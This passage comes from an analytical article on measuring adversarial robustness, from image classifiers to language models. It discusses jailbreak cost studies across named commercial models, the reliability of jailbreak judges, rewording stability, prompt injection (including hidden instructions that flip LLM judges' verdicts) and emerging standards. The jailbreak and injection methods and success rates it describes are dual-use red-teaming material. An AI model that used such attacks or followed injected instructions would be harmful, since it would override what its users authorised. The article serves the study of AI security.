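- A much larger radius produces hardly any more successes.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

The last result is impossible for a competent attack, because an attacker with no limit can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

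Suppose a network classifies 60% of images correctly under a white-box attack and 45% under a black-box attack with the same radius. Its robust accuracy is at most 45%, so the white-box attack missed adversarial versions of at least 15% of the images.

Averages can hide this problem, so Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image and counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose two attacks each reduce accuracy to 60%. If both fool the model on the same 40% of images, the combined accuracy is also 60%, but if they fool it on entirely different images, the combined accuracy is 20%.

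An evaluation with none of these signs can still be wrong. Athalye and colleagues say their list may not cover every case. Carlini and colleagues published a longer checklist in 2019. They ask researchers to state the threat model exactly, to attack the whole defence rather than part of it, and to confirm that a search twice as long finds nothing more. They also ask researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, but only if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the model.

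Another recommendation is to release the trained model and its code. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the conference defences as evaluating them. A defence that is hard to rebuild may go unbroken for years because nobody has time to test it.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following the checklist blindly. They based it on past mistakes and expected researchers to make different ones in future. They think a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item, and Madry's network, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not satisfy them all.

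### Measuring the computation behind an attack

A successful search also provides information about difficulty if someone records how much effort it took. Ehghaghi and colleagues object that a success rate after a fixed number of tries doesn't reflect differences in effort between tries or how early the attack worked. The attack success rate after ten tries is 100% both for a language model that complies with a harmful request on the first try and for one that first complies on the tenth.

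They count arithmetic operations instead. Running a language model takes roughly

2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

operations, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 4 trillion to process 250 tokens. The total for an attack includes the target model, any helper model that the attacker uses, and a further model that judges whether the answer is harmful. Let R(λ) be the share of harmful requests on which the attack has succeeded within λ steps, and C(λ) the average number of operations it has spent per request by then. Their main measure is

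C@0.5 = the smallest C(λ) for which R(λ) is at least 0.5

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three published attacks on ten open models of up to 8 billion parameters. One attack follows gradients and requires the model's weights, one uses a second language model to revise the prompt, and one applies fixed templates. Each attack had up to ten steps per request. The table shows C@0.5, in trillions of operations, for six of the models on a standard set of 200 harmful requests.

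| Model | Gradient | Revision | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base model | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3, trained on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, then trained on preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3, then trained by reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

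Tulu 3 was hardest to attack after its first stage of training, and the two later stages halved the effort needed for the template attack. For Qwen3-4B, extra safety training increased the effort needed for both attacks that don't require the weights. But an attacker can choose the easiest attack, and the effort needed for that rose only from 21.2 to 24.5, about 16%. For the safety-trained Qwen model, the effort also varied about fivefold between categories of harmful request.

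The gradient attack on Qwen3-4B, marked "not reached", succeeded on 36% of requests, compared with 86% for the templates and 98% for revision. An attacker with the weights can also use the templates and revision, so the model is no safer from that attacker than from one without the weights. The entry shows only that ten steps of this gradient search were not enough.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also report that the gradient attack used 20 times as much compute on the largest of three Qwen2.5 models as on the smallest. Most of that increase is because the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so every step takes more compute. The template attack used only 2.8 times as much, but its total includes the judge, which is the same size for every target. The success rates are easier to interpret. After ten steps, the gradient attack succeeded 99% of the time on the smallest model and 73%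 on the largest, while the template attack's success rate only fell from 99% to 94%.

None of these models is hard to attack in absolute terms. The gradient runs took three to ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. The totals leave out the work of inventing the attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they used no attacks adapted to particular defences.

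### Prices for commercial models

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, give costs in dollars for commercial models. Working with FAR.AI, they looked for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable ways of phrasing requests that make a language model comply with most harmful requests in a domain. The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one domain.

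They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. In June and July 2026, they tested 1,000 combinations chosen largely at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and continued only with the promising ones.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | In 500 expert attempts | Average cost of finding one at random |
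|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The dollar figures depend heavily on how they are calculated. Timm and colleagues also calculated the cost for an attacker who tests one combination at a time and stops at the first universal jailbreak. That cost is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges leave out biology, where random search found nothing for either model. If the attacker skips the cheap first test, the cost rises to $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives only $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, compared with $206 under the one-at-a-time method. Grok is the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest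 under either method, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the prices.

All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone without it would first have to collect the building blocks and write software to combine and test them.

### What zero successes in 1,000 attempts can show

Suppose a share p of all the combinations are universal jailbreaks for a given model. The chance that 1,000 random attempts all fail is (1 − p)^1000. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with no successes, set this chance to 5%:

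(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.003

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.3%. For n failed attempts, it is roughly 3/n (the rule of three). At a rate of 0.3%, 100 million combinations would include 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way from the same collection, and an expert's attempts succeeded much more often than random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% of the expert's attempts produced a universal jailbreak, compared with 1.8% of random attempts. On Grok 4.5, the rates were 77% and 6.3%.

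The expert's 500 failures on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore useful extra evidence, although they were not a random sample and don't give a bound by themselves. If random attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time and the expert had the same advantage as on Gemini, the expert would be expected to succeed about 38 times in 500 attempts. The expert never succeeded, so the rate for random attempts is probably well below 0.3%.

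Neither set of failures provides much evidence about other kinds of attack. Timm and colleagues left out every method that adjusts an attack in response to the target's answers, because these require too many resources to run at this scale. They also say that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. By Carlini and colleagues' standard, the test is therefore non-adaptive, and it is least informative about the two models that did best.

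### How the $14,200 bound arises

Leaving aside some corrections, Timm and colleagues' formula for an attacker who stops at the first success is

average cost = cost of testing one combination × number of combinations tested / number of successes

The formula divides by zero when there are no successes, so Timm and colleagues replace the number of successes with 3.0, which is −ln(0.05). This is the rule of three again, since an attacker who expects three successes has a 5% chance of getting none. With 1,000 combinations, the attacker would test about 334 on average before succeeding, so $14,200 corresponds to about $43 per combination.

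There are two reasons to treat this figure as rough. First, the formula depends on the cost of running the model, yet the report gives the same $14,200 wherever random search found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. Timm and colleagues don't explain why models from four companies should have the same figure.

Second, the calculation bounds the average cost, but they describe that bound as the least an attacker will have to spend. If one combination in 334 works, an attacker has about a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100, for less than $4,300.

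The automated judges' mistakes could also hide successes. They missed 23.6% of the responses that people classified as real jailbreaks. If these misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, below the 75% threshold. In biology, the judges missed a third, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67% on average. The misses can't be spread quite so evenly, because the expert's attempts produced ten biological jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3.

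Timm and colleagues reply that such errors don't affect the comparison between models because the error rates are similar. But they could measure the share of missed jailbreaks only for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. None of the 200 responses they checked from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was a real jailbreak, so that sample couldn't show how often the judges miss one. Judging errors probably don't explain the whole gap between 63 universal jailbreaks and none, but they do weaken the claim that there were exactly none.

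### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures difficulty by how long the institute's experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests took 10 minutes on the first system and more than 7 hours on the second.

This is an improvement, but the two times don't measure quite the same work. On the first system, the tester used a publicly known weakness, so the 10 minutes exclude the time others spent discovering it. On the second, the tester had to develop a new jailbreak. If someone published the new jailbreak, the next attacker might also need only minutes, unless the developer had already fixed the weakness.

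In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies (2025) calls expert time "a pretty rough metric". Another expert might have needed two hours or twenty, and a single time for each system doesn't show the spread. The time also depends on what the attacker wants. On one model, Davies's team took about 5 hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours.

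The Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Its report covers models released up to October 2025, so this doesn't prove that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have one too, but it is a good reason to expect that a determined expert could find something that FAR.AI's toolkit did not. Such an expert might also cost less than random search. At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of work costs $1,400, about a tenth of FAR.AI's bound.

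### Why a dated lower bound can still be useful

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the cost of finding an adversarial input. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak for $58, the cheapest way to find one costs no more than that, at least for people with the same tools. A failed search gives a lower bound, but only for one method used by one group of testers. The budgeted definition of robustness requires a lower bound that holds for every attacker, and no number of failed searches can establish one.

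The narrower bound can still help with practical decisions, because real attackers also work at a particular time with limited skill and money. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare it with the older practice in computer security of rating a system by the work needed to break it. They argue that defenders should aim to make attacks take more work or money than realistic attackers can spend, rather than make them impossible. The UK AI Security Institute says that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay misuse while governments and others prepare. A safeguard that withstands most attackers for a year is valuable for that purpose even if someone breaks it later.

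One objection is that nobody knows how quickly such a bound goes out of date. Davies reports that whenever defenders made progress, his team of attackers developed more sophisticated methods, and he expects this to continue. A bound is also less convincing if only the developer has tried to break the model. The bound for Madry's network is more convincing than most because several groups attacked the network over the years and lowered its measured accuracy only a little.

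## Does closeness keep any meaning for language models?

Changing an image enough can change its correct label, so the informal definition has to limit how far an attacker may change it. But developers forbid language models from producing certain outputs, such as instructions for building explosives, whatever the user types. A model that produces those instructions has failed even if the prompt is unlike any written before.

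Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, distinguish these two kinds of safety property. Write f for a classifier, M(p) for a language model's response to a prompt p, and H for the set of forbidden responses:

- input-dependent: f(x′) is the right answer for x, for every x′ close to x
- input-independent: M(p) is not in H, for every prompt p

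An input-independent property, such as a ban on certain outputs, applies whatever the input is. It is defined without a starting input or a radius, so a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to break such a ban, doesn't have to be close to any particular input.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues point out that even the small-perturbation problem remains unsolved after a decade of work. They argue that language models have made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

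The first difficulty is defining H, because nobody has a formal definition of "harmful". Suppose someone pastes a harmful text into a prompt and asks the model to repeat it. If the model complies, its response is in H, but the attack reveals no meaningful weakness because the attacker already had the text. To exclude this case, we have to consider what the response adds to the prompt. Whether a response is harmful therefore depends partly on the prompt, even though no prompt serves as a starting point.

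Language models are harder to defend than image classifiers because certificates and adversarial training, the best defences for images, rely on a bounded set of allowed inputs. Text changes in whole tokens, which makes gradients much less useful for finding attacks, and people still find better attacks than programs do. Some attackers can also retrain a model whose weights are public. Retraining an image classifier to give wrong answers would be too easy to be worth studying.

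Evaluation is harder because someone has to read the responses and decide whether they are harmful. A model that refuses every request never gives a prohibited response, so evaluators also have to measure usefulness. Companies often change their models without announcing it, which makes tests hard to repeat.

Evaluators have also lost a useful check, that an attack with no limit on how much it can change the input should always succeed. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that this check doesn't work for language models, because attacks on them already have no such limit and many still fail without considerable human effort.

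### Four replies

Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views, including that the field is finally working on real security. Researchers could define a toy problem for language, such as one that allows only limited changes to a sentence, but they have mostly chosen to study realistic attackers. This choice explains why the problems became harder, but it doesn't make progress easier to measure.

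Rando and colleagues dispute the view that a ban on certain outputs should be easier to enforce than correct classification. On that view, a language model only has to avoid them in every context, while a classifier has to answer "guacamole" for pictures of guacamole and never for pictures of cats. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms. An attacker can even split a harmful question into harmless ones, so that no single response belongs in H.

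Some developers would settle for layers of safeguards that make failures rare. Rando and colleagues accept that these safeguards protect users, but warn that outsiders can't properly test systems that are complicated and secret.

Newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of typical attacks but see hardly any improvement in the worst case. The jailbreak tests by Timm and colleagues are good evidence of progress against typical attacks, but they don't include adaptive attacks, so they are little evidence about the worst case.

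### Smaller problems with checkable answers

Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to separate how well a model keeps to its rules under attack from what its developer chose to forbid. Their example is that some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, even though some developers never trained their models to avoid it.

In an invented example, model A copies protected text in response to 60% of ordinary requests and 62% of requests under attack, while model B does so for 2% and 40%. B copies less under attack, so a benchmark would rank it as more robust. But the attack raised B's rate by 38 points and A's by only 2, because A had hardly any restriction to break. A publisher worried about copying should look at the rates under attack, while the increases are the figures to use when judging whether a method of enforcing rules works.

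They also suggest narrower tests, such as whether an attack can make a model use a slur, which a program can check by searching for the word. In another test, a developer trains a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. The evaluator then knows that a successful input exists and can tell exactly when an attack succeeds. This partly restores the lost check, because a failed search must have missed an input that works.

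The main objection to narrow tests, which Schwinn and colleagues discuss themselves, is that real systems combine a model with filters and monitoring, so a method that does well on a narrow test may fail in a real system. People studying the full problem have found serious weaknesses in language models that automatic attacks had missed. Schwinn and colleagues therefore propose narrow tests as a complement to that work. Rando and colleagues take a similar position. They think attacks on vaguely defined problems are worth publishing when the danger is clear and immediate, but that scientific understanding requires well-defined problems.

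### Who decides whether an attack worked?

For an image, the evaluator compares two labels. For a harmful request, early studies counted an attack as successful if the response contained no standard refusal phrases. This check takes little compute, but a response that doesn't refuse can still contain nothing useful. Most researchers now use another language model to judge the responses.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares phrase matching and a GPT-4 judge with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 responses. Phrase matching agreed with the experts 62% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed 92% of the time. Both missed 13.2% of the real successes, but phrase matching wrongly counted 53.2% of the failures as successes, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4.

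Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of such errors. If α is the true success rate, then on average

reported rate = (share of successes detected) × α + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

With the error rates above and a true success rate of 10%, phrase matching would report 57% and the GPT-4 judge 13%.

A judge that is equally accurate on two models can also report different success rates for them, even if the true rates are the same. Suppose half of all attacks succeed on each model. On the first model's responses, the judge detects 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures. On the second model's, it detects 76% and flags 16%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but it reports success rates of 60% and 46%, so the second model appears safer than the first, although it isn't.

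Errors also accumulate when an attack gets many chances. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% success for its own attack, which could use 392 responses per request, and 31% for a rival, which had one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%. Likewise, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently of each other, would flag at least one of 392 harmless responses 98% of the time.

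Some requests in benchmarks aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that a published study had listed as violating OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that plainly broke no rule.

### How reliable are the judges?

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six published judging methods on two sets of human-labelled responses, one of 400 that includes refusals and one of 330 that excludes them. The best method, JADES, divides the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, though its developers compiled the first set. A judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench reached 85.5% on the second set, but labelling every response a failure would have scored 78%, and more than a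 third of the successes the judge reported were false.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports far worse results for judges, which on average did only slightly better than guessing. The study collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models under several attacks, and tested four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The classifier from HarmBench, another benchmark, had agreed with people on 88.3% of Mu's first set, but its accuracy here fell as low as 45% for one combination of model and attack.

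Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers selected the responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only responses that an earlier judge had flagged as harmful, and they rated 78% of these harmless. The sample therefore has few easy cases, such as plain refusals, and many that the earlier judge got wrong. If 90% of all responses are obvious and a judge gets these right, it can guess on the rest and still be 95% accurate overall. But refusals can't be the whole explanation, because the HarmBench classifier also did fairly well on Mu's second set, which has none. Evidently, a judge's accuracy on one set of responses doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another.

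Newer judges still disagree about how many responses are harmful. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) had five recent models judge the same 6,840 responses. GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5% of them harmful, Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 20.0%, and the other three labeled between 58% and 66%. The comparison doesn't show whether the majority is too strict or Gemini is too lenient, and agreement among judges isn't proof, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found cases where judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

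Human judgment is the usual reference, but it can be wrong. Rando and colleagues note that someone without expertise can hardly tell whether bomb-making instructions would work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* avoids this problem by asking its labellers whether the model tried to comply, rather than whether the instructions would work. That is easier to judge, but it also counts useless instructions as harmful.

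A judge's verdict should also stay the same when a response keeps its meaning but changes its wording or language. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested this with six judges and about 350 prompts in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts on the same response in six languages matched only 80% of the time. Four of the other five judges matched more than 98% of the time, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues warn that a judge can reach such high figures by giving nearly every response the same verdict. The informal definition applies here in almost its original form, because there is a starting input, a small change and an answer that should stay the same.

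### The same question in other words

Closeness still makes sense for the many questions that have one right answer. The starting input is the original question, and the allowed set contains every rewording that asks the same thing. It is hard to decide which rewordings qualify, as it is with distances between texts generally.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They discarded rewordings that shared too many words with the original, then used two automatic checks to remove any that had changed the meaning. They tested 13 models, with random sampling turned off so that the same prompt should always get the same answer. These are the results for GPT-4.1, the strongest model on the factual questions:

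| Benchmark | Correct, original wording | Correct, average over wordings | Usual grade differs from the original's | Grades differ between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (facts) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

On SimpleQA, average accuracy hardly changed because gains on some questions offset losses on others, but the grade depended on the wording for nearly a third of the questions. The factual benchmarks also have a grade for declining to answer, so some of these changes are from a wrong answer to no answer. Across all the models, the most common grade across rewordings differed from the grade for the original wording on up to 23% of questions.

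Some of the instability may come from faulty rewordings. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed that the two questions asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. If 5% of rewordings changed the meaning and each question had five rewordings, about 23% of questions would have at least one faulty version. A faulty version doesn't always change the grade, and Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks left their conclusions unchanged. Still, the smaller figures in the last column deserve some caution.

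Their measures correspond closely to the definitions for images. The share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording is a form of robust accuracy, and average accuracy over the wordings is a form of probabilistic robustness. Since they tried only a few rewordings and didn't search for harmful ones, the first figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) searches for harmful rewordings by training a model to produce ones that preserve the meaning but expose unstable answers. The harmful rewordings it found were about as long and as grammatically complex as the harmless ones, so complicated phrasing doesn't seem to explain the failures.

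Benchmarks can still be useful for ranking models even if rewording the questions changes the scores. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment with five rewordings of nearly 54,000 questions. Faghih and colleagues report that scores fell significantly but the rankings mostly stayed the same. This is more reassuring for someone choosing between models than for someone who asks a question once, in their own words.

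### Pictures and questions together

Many language models also accept images, and pixels can still be changed by any amount. If x is a picture and q is a question about it, the fixed-radius definition needs almost no change. The model should answer q correctly for every picture within ε of x. This only works if q has a right answer. If the attacker wants forbidden text, the picture is part of the prompt and need not resemble any original.

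A stable answer can also mean that the model isn't using the image. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested systems that answer questions about microscope slides of human tissue. For one of them, SlideChat, removing the slide or substituting the wrong one made no detectable difference to accuracy. Such a system could be very robust to small pixel changes, for the same reason that a classifier that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust. Rewording the question had more effect, changing between 8% and 23% of answers across four systems, with no detectable change in average accuracy.

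### Instructions hidden in a document

Language models increasingly read documents and then act on a user's behalf, for example by sending emails. An outsider who controls part of a document can hide instructions in it, an attack called prompt injection. Rando and colleagues list this attack among the problems with unbounded attackers, since the hidden text can have any length and content. But unlike a jailbreak, a prompt injection has a natural starting input, the clean document.

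Let u be the user's request, c the clean document and t the text that the outsider adds. The allowed set is then

U(u, c) = all pairs (u, c with t added), for any t

This limits which part of the input the attacker may change, but not how much they may change it. The limit depends on who controls each part of the input, so nobody has to choose a radius.

Requiring exactly the same response to the clean and altered documents would be too strict. If someone adds a sentence moving a meeting to Friday, a good summary should mention Friday. If they add an order to forward the user's inbox, a good summary may mention the order, but the model shouldn't obey it. With either document, the model must do only what the user has authorised. Evaluators can often verify this without a judge, for example by checking whether an email was sent. Rando and colleagues add that realistic tests take substantial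 resources to build, and that many studies only simulate the environment and go back to using model judges.

Maloyan treats hidden instructions more directly as perturbations. For a model that chooses between fixed options, let R be the expected probability that its decision survives small changes to the input. Maloyan proves that the model's vulnerability to attacks is at most 1 − R if the attacks are also small, local changes. If decisions survive 90% of the time, vulnerability is at most 10%. For other attacks, Maloyan offers only a model fitted to data. This limitation matters because an outsider can add more than a few words.

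The responses that judges read may also contain hidden instructions. In Maloyan's experiments, the best attack changed the verdict of a small open judge, Gemma-3-4B, 73.8% of the time. A majority vote among seven different models reduced this to 19.3%. Maloyan designed both the attack and the defence, so someone else might well find an attack that works better against the majority vote.

### One property or several?

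| Property | Starting input | What the attacker may change | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability under rewording | Original question | Wording but not meaning | The answer is right |
| Robustness to altered images | Original picture | Pixels, within a radius | The answer is right |
| Robustness to hidden instructions | Clean document | Text the outsider controls | The model does only what the user authorised |
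| A ban on harmful output | None | Everything | The response is not forbidden |

One can write all four as a condition that must hold for every input in an allowed set. For a ban, that set contains every prompt. They are still different properties, because a model can have some of them without the others. An assistant that understands every request perfectly and obeys whoever wrote it would be stable under rewording, but it would follow hidden instructions and break every ban. A model that refuses everything would satisfy the ban and ignore hidden instructions, but it would never answer a question correctly.

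Closeness also has a different role in each case. For questions and pictures, it keeps the right answer fixed. For hidden instructions, comparison with the clean document separates what the user asked for from what the outsider added. For a ban on certain responses, closeness can help only with diagnosis, because a forbidden response is a failure whether or not anyone has tried a similar request. If a model refuses a request and then complies with a close rewording, this suggests that the refusal depended on particular words.

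## Can the definition become an evaluation standard?

Two testers can expect the same result for the same model only if they use the same inputs, the same judge and the same amount of searching. The informal definition doesn't specify any of these, so researchers, standards bodies and legislators have tried to write rules that do.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

One attempt at a standard dropped the requirement that adversarial inputs be close to an original input. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which defenders would submit image classifiers and attackers could try to fool them with any clear picture of a bird or a bicycle. They chose this task because people can tell the two apart in almost any picture, classifiers could already get every ordinary test photograph right, and the task was hard to solve without machine learning.

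An attack with no starting input has no original label to copy, so people have to label every image. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explains that this human labelling allows attackers to submit arbitrary images. At least three labellers check each image, and it counts only if all of them are certain. They may answer "definitely yes" only if they are confident that no other labeller would say no. The image must also show a bird or bicycle that fills at least half of it, with no part hidden or cut off, and toys and paintings don't count.

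These conditions remove nearly all disputes about the true label, but they also remove many inputs that matter. A self-driving car often has to recognise a bicycle half hidden behind a parked van, and a classifier that can't do this could still win the contest. Requiring unanimity also favours the defender. If each labeller independently doubts a valid picture 5% of the time, three labellers will reject about 14% of valid attacks. Brown and colleagues expected attackers to submit a similar picture after such a rejection, and planned for a review board to recheck every rejected picture before awarding the main prize.

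A classifier may answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain, and a single confident mistake on a valid picture defeats it. Abstaining on an attacker's picture never counts as a mistake, because a system that detects its own uncertainty can ask for help. For example, a home assistant that may have misheard a name can ask for confirmation before sending a private message. To stop defenders from submitting a model that always abstains, the rules also require correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. Allowing abstention suits systems that have someone to ask, but an attacker who only wants to stop a system from working could still do so by making it abstain.

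Brown and colleagues designed their contest to find models that make no confident mistakes, not just models whose mistakes are hard to find, so attackers receive the weights and all the code. Because nobody can check every possible picture, they set a time limit. The first defence to survive 90 days of attacks would win half the prize money, and the other half would go to attackers. A win would therefore be evidence only that the model's mistakes are hard to find.

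The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two that alter pixels and one that rotates and shifts the picture. An ordinary network got only 1.6% of pictures right under one pixel attack and 4.0% under the other. The contest's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists a network that Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted in December 2019. It scored 100% against all three attacks. All these scores leave out the 20% of pictures on which a model may abstain. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the page shows that in April 2020 the organisers were checking this result and preparing to open the main contest.

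It apparently never opened. Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a listing updated in December 2025, dates the last change to the contest's code to September 2020. Nobody has therefore tried the proposed rules on unanimity, abstention and the 90 days with prize money at stake.

*Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) describes a 2021 contest in which human referees gave an altered photograph no points if its meaning had changed, and otherwise scored its image quality. This makes closeness a matter of degree, so a slightly damaged picture loses points instead of being disqualified. However, two referees can easily give the same picture different marks for quality.

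### Official and industry texts

The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, dates from March 2025. It standardises vocabulary but does not specify tests. In one passage, an adversarial example must be similar to an original sample, for instance "according to certain distance metrics", while in another the change is only "often" minimal. NIST's real-world cases include people who tried to fool a face-recognition service with masks or pictures of somebody else, which did not involve slightly altering an original input. NIST also puts the "semantic distance" between a forbidden word and a drawing of that word in keyboard characters at exactly zero, although the edit distance between them is large.

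Such a loose definition is reasonable in a text that has to name every known kind of attack, but nobody could run a test from it. NIST complains that results in the field are "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods. It also suggests that testing a model before release can make finding an attack take more effort than likely attackers can manage, but it doesn't say how much effort that is.

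The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys assessment methods. Part 2 (2023) deals with formal methods, which prove that a property holds for every input in a set. Search effort doesn't matter once there is such a proof, but the user still chooses the set and the property, so two users can both follow Part 2 and prove different things about the same network.

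Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, which include uses in healthcare, policing and employment, to be resilient when outsiders try to change their behaviour by exploiting their vulnerabilities. It describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. This is almost exactly Goodfellow's broad definition, and it doesn't require the input to be close to an original one. Countermeasures must suit the circumstances and the risks, but the article doesn't specify a test or a score.

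Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the details, and the law presumes that a developer who follows one has met the duties it covers. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two standards bodies, to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.

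Whoever writes these standards will have to be careful with the word "small". Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, point out that what counts as a small change is a matter of choice, and they give an example in which even a perfect classifier is sensitive to small changes. Inputs are random points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the true label depends on which side of the equator a point lies. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/n on average, and most points are close to the equator. In fact,

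Pr [ distance from the equatorial plane ≥ 1/n^(1/4) ] ≤ 1/√n

With 3,072 dimensions, at least 98% of points are within 0.134 of that plane, while opposite points on the sphere are 2 apart. The perfect classifier for this task would therefore fail a standard that required a model's answer to stay the same under every small change. Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so these numbers don't apply to them. But the example shows that a standard has to specify whether the model should keep its answer when the true label changes.

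MLCommons, an industry consortium, has a more definite test for language models. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, which is a draft. They quote a planned international standard according to which jailbreaks cannot be prevented entirely, only made rarer and less harmful, so the benchmark measures how much an attack lowers a model's score:

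Resilience Gap = share of safe answers without attacks − share of safe answers under attack

The testers apply a fixed set of publicly known jailbreaks to prompts from an existing safety benchmark, then use the same automated evaluator to score answers to the original and modified prompts. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that 35 of 39 text models received a lower grade under attack, and that the average safety score fell by 19.81 points. MLCommons planned a full version for early 2026.

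FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards together with its leaderboard in July 2026. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the Standard sets out popular jailbreak techniques, and ways of combining them, that a leading model should withstand. It includes only attacks that other developers already defend against, so it is hard for a developer to argue that the demands are unrealistic, but it also leaves out any attack that defeats every company's models. The leaderboard also measures search effort by estimating the cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

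| Text | Starting input | Allowed set | Closeness | Judge | Search effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | None | Any clear picture of a bird or bicycle | None | Unanimous labellers | 90 days of open attack |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Usually an original sample | Depends on the attacker | "Certain distance metrics" | Open | Open |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | User's choice | User's choice | User's choice | User's choice | Not needed for a proof |
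| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
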